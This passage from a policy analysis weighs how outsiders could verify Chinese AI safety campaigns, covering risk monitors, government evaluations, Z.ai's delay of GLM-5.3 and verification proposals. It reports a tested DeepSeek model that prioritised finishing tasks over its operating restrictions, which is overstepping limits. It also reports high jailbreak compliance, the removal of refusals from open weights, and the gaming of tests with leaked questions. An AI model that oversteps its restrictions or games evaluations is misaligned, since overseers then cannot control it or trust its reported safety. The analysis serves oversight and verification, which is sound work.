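Testing the models themselves measures the risk more directly. Concordia AI does this regularly through its Frontier AI Risk Monitor, which runs benchmarks on models from Chinese and foreign developers. The first edition included models from 15 developers. The monitor covers cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. In each area, it combines a model's capability with the strength of its safeguards to produce a Risk Index, which rises if the model becomes more capable or its safeguards get weaker.

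In that first edition, *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, Concordia AI reported that the highest Risk Index so far had risen over the previous year by 31% for cyber offence, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control. The GPT and Claude models stayed consistently low, while DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models rose early and then declined in cyber offence. These Chinese models became less risky on this measure without any campaign on frontier safeguards, so an improvement after a future campaign might have happened anyway.

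The 2026 results are mixed. In May, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse had improved in the first quarter while safety against loss of control had stagnated. Concordia launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July, and on 12 August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Such a large rise so soon after a new version could partly reflect changes in method, so comparing the new figures directly with those from 2025 would be risky.

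The monitor is probably most useful for studying compliance because it includes American models. If Chinese models improved after a campaign and American ones did not, the campaign would be a more plausible cause than general technical progress. An observer would still want to see improvement in the area the campaign targeted. If models answered fewer dangerous biology questions after a campaign on hacking, that would suggest some other cause.

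Other Chinese tests are less helpful. CAICT anonymises most of its results, so if its next ratings included no high-risk models, outsiders couldn't tell which company had improved. Fangcun AI, a safety company, did name the model when it tested DeepSeek's version 4.1. According to Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*, it found substantial improvement over earlier DeepSeek models, with results close to those of leading closed models in several areas, but also cases in which the model prioritised finishing a task over its operating restrictions. Fangcun benefits commercially when companies want safety tests, but this gives it no obvious reason to praise DeepSeek.

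Foreign governments also test Chinese models, and they need no permission when the weights are public. In September 2025 the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 had complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, against 8% for the American comparison models. The evaluation covered only R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, and an article carried by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC noted that DeepSeek had released newer models by the time it appeared. A large fall in the 94% figure after a campaign would be decent evidence that developers had strengthened their models' refusals. It would be much weaker evidence that risk had fallen, because users can remove refusals from open-weight models.

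The joint American and British evaluation of Kimi K3 in July 2026 is more relevant to capability. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* took it as a sign that alarm about open-weight models may exceed the threat. The article also quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warning that open models with near-leading cyber skills would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Brockman runs a competitor, but the evaluation of Kimi K3 doesn't refute a warning about GLM-5.3, which is a different model.

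Outsiders can't count on the US government to keep publishing its evaluations. According to Asia Society, officials reportedly told CAISI in June 2026 to pause publishing its reports while the government implemented a new executive order. Beijing can also easily dismiss CAISI's reports on Chinese models as the work of a rival government, even when the measurements are sound.

All these tests cover only the models that developers, and perhaps officials, decide to release. This becomes a bigger problem the better a campaign works, because a developer that finds a dangerous ability may withhold the model. Good results could mean that a developer fixed a problem, that there was none, or that it released a safer model and kept the dangerous one for itself.

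Secret orders can cause the opposite mistake, in which observers overlook the government's role. If the CAC privately told Moonshot to remove a model's hacking ability, a tester would find the model weaker at hacking and might credit Moonshot's caution. If the CAC told Moonshot to delay a release, observers would see no new model for a few months and might blame a chip shortage.

### The two-week delay of GLM-5.3

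Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 shows how hard it is to infer why a company acted as it did. On 14 August 2026 the company announced the model but said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). During that time, only selected security partners would get access, in controlled environments. The weights have since become public, and the model's Hugging Face page, *GLM-5.3*, has shown about 410,000 downloads in a month and 37 compressed versions.

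Z.ai attributed the delay to caution. It wrote on the page that the model's cyber capability had "developed faster than we expected" as it scaled up post-training, the later stage of training that shapes a model's skills and behaviour. On ExploitGym, a test of exploiting software flaws, GLM-5.3 completed 130 of 869 tasks with a six-hour limit, while its predecessor completed 39. A company surprised by that result has good reason to pause and investigate. But Z.ai can't have been completely surprised, because Axios reports that it had deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities. Z.ai also fixed the length of the delay in advance, and its page gives many benchmark scores but no findings from the safety review. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether any finding would have stopped the release.

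Officials may have asked for the delay. MOFCOM had been holding closed-door talks with developers since June, and on 8 July *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported that policy analysts thought a regulatory shift might be imminent. But company leaders told Graylin and colleagues that they had felt no government pressure to close their models, though they might not have admitted it to foreign visitors. The length of the delay is stronger evidence against an official request, because an official worried about foreigners getting GLM-5.3 would be unlikely to accept a delay of only two weeks. *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (EconoTimes, 2026) also reported that the ministries proposed export controls on AI hacking tools only in October, when the weights were already available.

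The delay also made commercial sense. Calling a model too capable to release immediately is good advertising, and on the same day Z.ai opened a website crediting its models with finding more than 2,400 security flaws. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. Competition may have affected the timing. Z.ai compared GLM-5.3 with a DeepSeek model labelled "0813", which came out one day earlier if the label is a date. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, and DeepSeek's model scored 83.3%. That small lead gave Z.ai a reason to announce its result before it was ready to release the weights.

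These explanations are compatible, and a mixture of caution and publicity seems most likely. The case for official guidance is the weakest of the three, but a private request would leave little evidence. Caution will look more likely if Z.ai publishes what reviewers find in its next models and postpones a release when a test goes badly. An official request will look more likely if several developers delay their models in the same fortnight. Moonshot weakened Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability in October, which is slight evidence for a common cause, although Moonshot may just have followed Z.ai's example.

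Whatever the reason, the delay could have reduced the risk a little by giving security partners time to find and fix flaws before attackers had the model. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control what people did with the weights after release.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Observers can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, to calculate how much an official announcement of success should change their minds. The probabilities below are invented to show the method and are not estimates about China.

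Suppose a campaign has required frontier developers to test for a hacking ability and correct what they find. Before seeing any results, an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that the developers have complied. The observer expects the CAC to announce success in 90% of the cases where they have complied and in 70% of the cases where they haven't, because officials have reasons to announce success either way. After an announcement, the probability of compliance is

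*(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7) = 0.27 / 0.76 ≈ 36%.*

Now suppose that, instead of an announcement, the observer sees an independent team test the released models. The models pass in 80% of the cases where developers have complied and in 20% of the cases where they haven't. After a pass, the probability is

*(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 63%.*

| Evidence | Chance if developers comply | Chance if they don't | Probability of compliance afterwards |
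|---|---|---|---|
| Official success report | 90% | 70% | 36% |
| No success report | 10% | 30% | 12.5% |
| Independent test passed | 80% | 20% | 63% |
| Independent test failed | 20% | 80% | 10% |

The success report adds little because the observer expected one anyway. The ratio between the chance of seeing the evidence if there is compliance and the chance if there isn't is 9 to 7 for the report and 4 to 1 for the test. With these numbers, the absence of a report is much more informative than the report itself. Observers should therefore be suspicious of a campaign that begins with heavy publicity and ends without a closing report.

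Announcements of success from all 31 provincial-level governments might be little more informative than one, because the provinces answer to the same superiors and have the same reasons to exaggerate. Treating each announcement as separate evidence would unjustifiably raise the observer's estimate of the probability of compliance above 99.9%.

The independent test would also be less informative if developers learned the questions in advance and trained their models to pass. If non-compliant developers then passed 50% of the time instead of 20%, a pass would raise the probability of compliance only to about 41%. An observer therefore needs to know who ran the test, who saw the questions and whether the developer chose which model to submit.

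### Proposals for verification

Outsiders would need China to give someone access to learn much more. Researchers have proposed several ways to verify international AI agreements, mostly for limits on large-scale training or deployment.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent approaches to verification. One uses security features built into AI chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. A government that defeated one approach would still have to defeat the others. But much of the hardware doesn't exist yet, and nobody has tested it against a determined state. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) is more optimistic and concludes that states could verify many agreements without speculative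 advances in technology.

Verifying compliance could require enormous access. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs above 10^24 operations and keeping any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in monitored facilities. The largest Chinese training runs use about twenty times that many operations. Such monitoring could show whether China had paused training, but it would require opening practically every serious AI data centre in both countries to inspection. Neither government has come close to offering this.

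A campaign on testing would need access to models and records more than to chips. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the closest working example, an American pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models. METR also saw the models' raw chains of thought (the unedited reasoning they produce before answering) and private information about how the companies used and monitored AI. This access lets an evaluator examine unreleased models, which tests of public weights cannot cover.

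The four companies took part voluntarily, and none of them was Chinese. DeepSeek or Moonshot would have reasons to refuse an American evaluator, including trade secrets and any chips they do not want to disclose. A Chinese evaluator might get access more easily, but foreigners would have to decide how far to trust it. China's AI safety association is a natural candidate to deal with foreign institutes, but AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found in 2025 that the association had no dedicated staff or budget.

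Under Asia Society's more modest 2026 proposal, the US-China talks would need at least one to two years to produce a layered arrangement of political oversight, narrow confidence-building measures and exchanges between technical bodies. They would start with cybersecurity and the misuse of AI in biology. Cybersecurity may be harder, because each side suspects the other of hacking it and the new American benchmark for cyber capabilities is classified. If neither government can see the other's test, a statement that a model passed is as hard to verify as any other official report of success.

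China could let outsiders check some results without admitting foreign inspectors. For each open-weight model tested in a campaign, the CAC could publish who tested it, what they found and a cryptographic hash of the weights (a short code, computed from the weights, that changes if anyone alters them). A foreign institute could download the weights, use the hash to confirm that they were the ones the Chinese team had tested, and run its own test. The two teams would not have to share dangerous test questions. A false claim of safety would be risky because any competent laboratory could contradict it.

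Outside observers could easily test only the models that developers release. To check that a developer had withheld a dangerous model, they would have to test it inside a secure facility and inspect the company's records for copies, and they could still miss a model the company had not declared. If a campaign led developers to release fewer weights, foreign institutes would have fewer models they could easily test.
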